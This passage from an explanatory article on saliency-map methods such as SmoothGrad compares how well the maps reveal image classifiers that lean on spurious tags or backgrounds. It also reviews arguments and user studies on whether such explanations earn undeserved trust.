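| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

A tag is a sharp, high-contrast shape, and the maps highlighted it almost as strongly when the classifier did not use it as when it did. For dogs, the raw gradient map matched the tag better when the classifier did not use it. Averaging widened the difference between the two cases on the hand X-rays and the dogs but almost erased it on the knee X-rays. When the irrelevant signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, neither method highlighted it well, with scores of 0.30 or less on all three sets of images. Even a viewer who knows exactly what to look for would struggle to use the maps to tell these classifiers apart.

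### Unearned trust and unreadable maps

In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) reviewed SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP and concluded that relying on such methods may be worse than not using them. Galinkin cites experiments in which people believed an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. Developers may also choose the model whose explanations please them most. A method that makes maps more pleasing would worsen both problems unless it also made the maps more accurate.

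One reply is that an unreadable map is useless, however faithful it is. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of the network's weights, which would be a perfectly faithful explanation but wouldn't help anyone understand the network. A simpler explanation may mislead because it leaves things out, so they expect the most useful one to lie somewhere in between. If averaging removes only detail that viewers couldn't have used, it doesn't make the map less useful to them.

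The SmoothGrad experiments partly support the reply. SmoothGrad maps helped people predict the husky classifier's behavior, while raw gradient maps hardly helped. SmoothGrad also did not make people more willing to recommend a defective classifier. In 2020, participants rated the classifier that relied on backgrounds slightly lower with SmoothGrad than with the raw gradient, and in 2022, participants rated it lower with SmoothGrad than with no map. Galinkin's worry comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, and no one has shown that it applies to noise averaging.

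People in these tasks were told to look for flaws or learn the classifier's rules, and they had time to do it. But a doctor who glances at a heatmap to confirm a diagnosis may well treat a clean outline around the suspicious area as a reason to agree. A clear picture isn't enough by itself, because the control maps in the prediction experiment marked conspicuous parts of each photograph without using the classifier, and people who studied them predicted its answers no better than people who had seen no maps.
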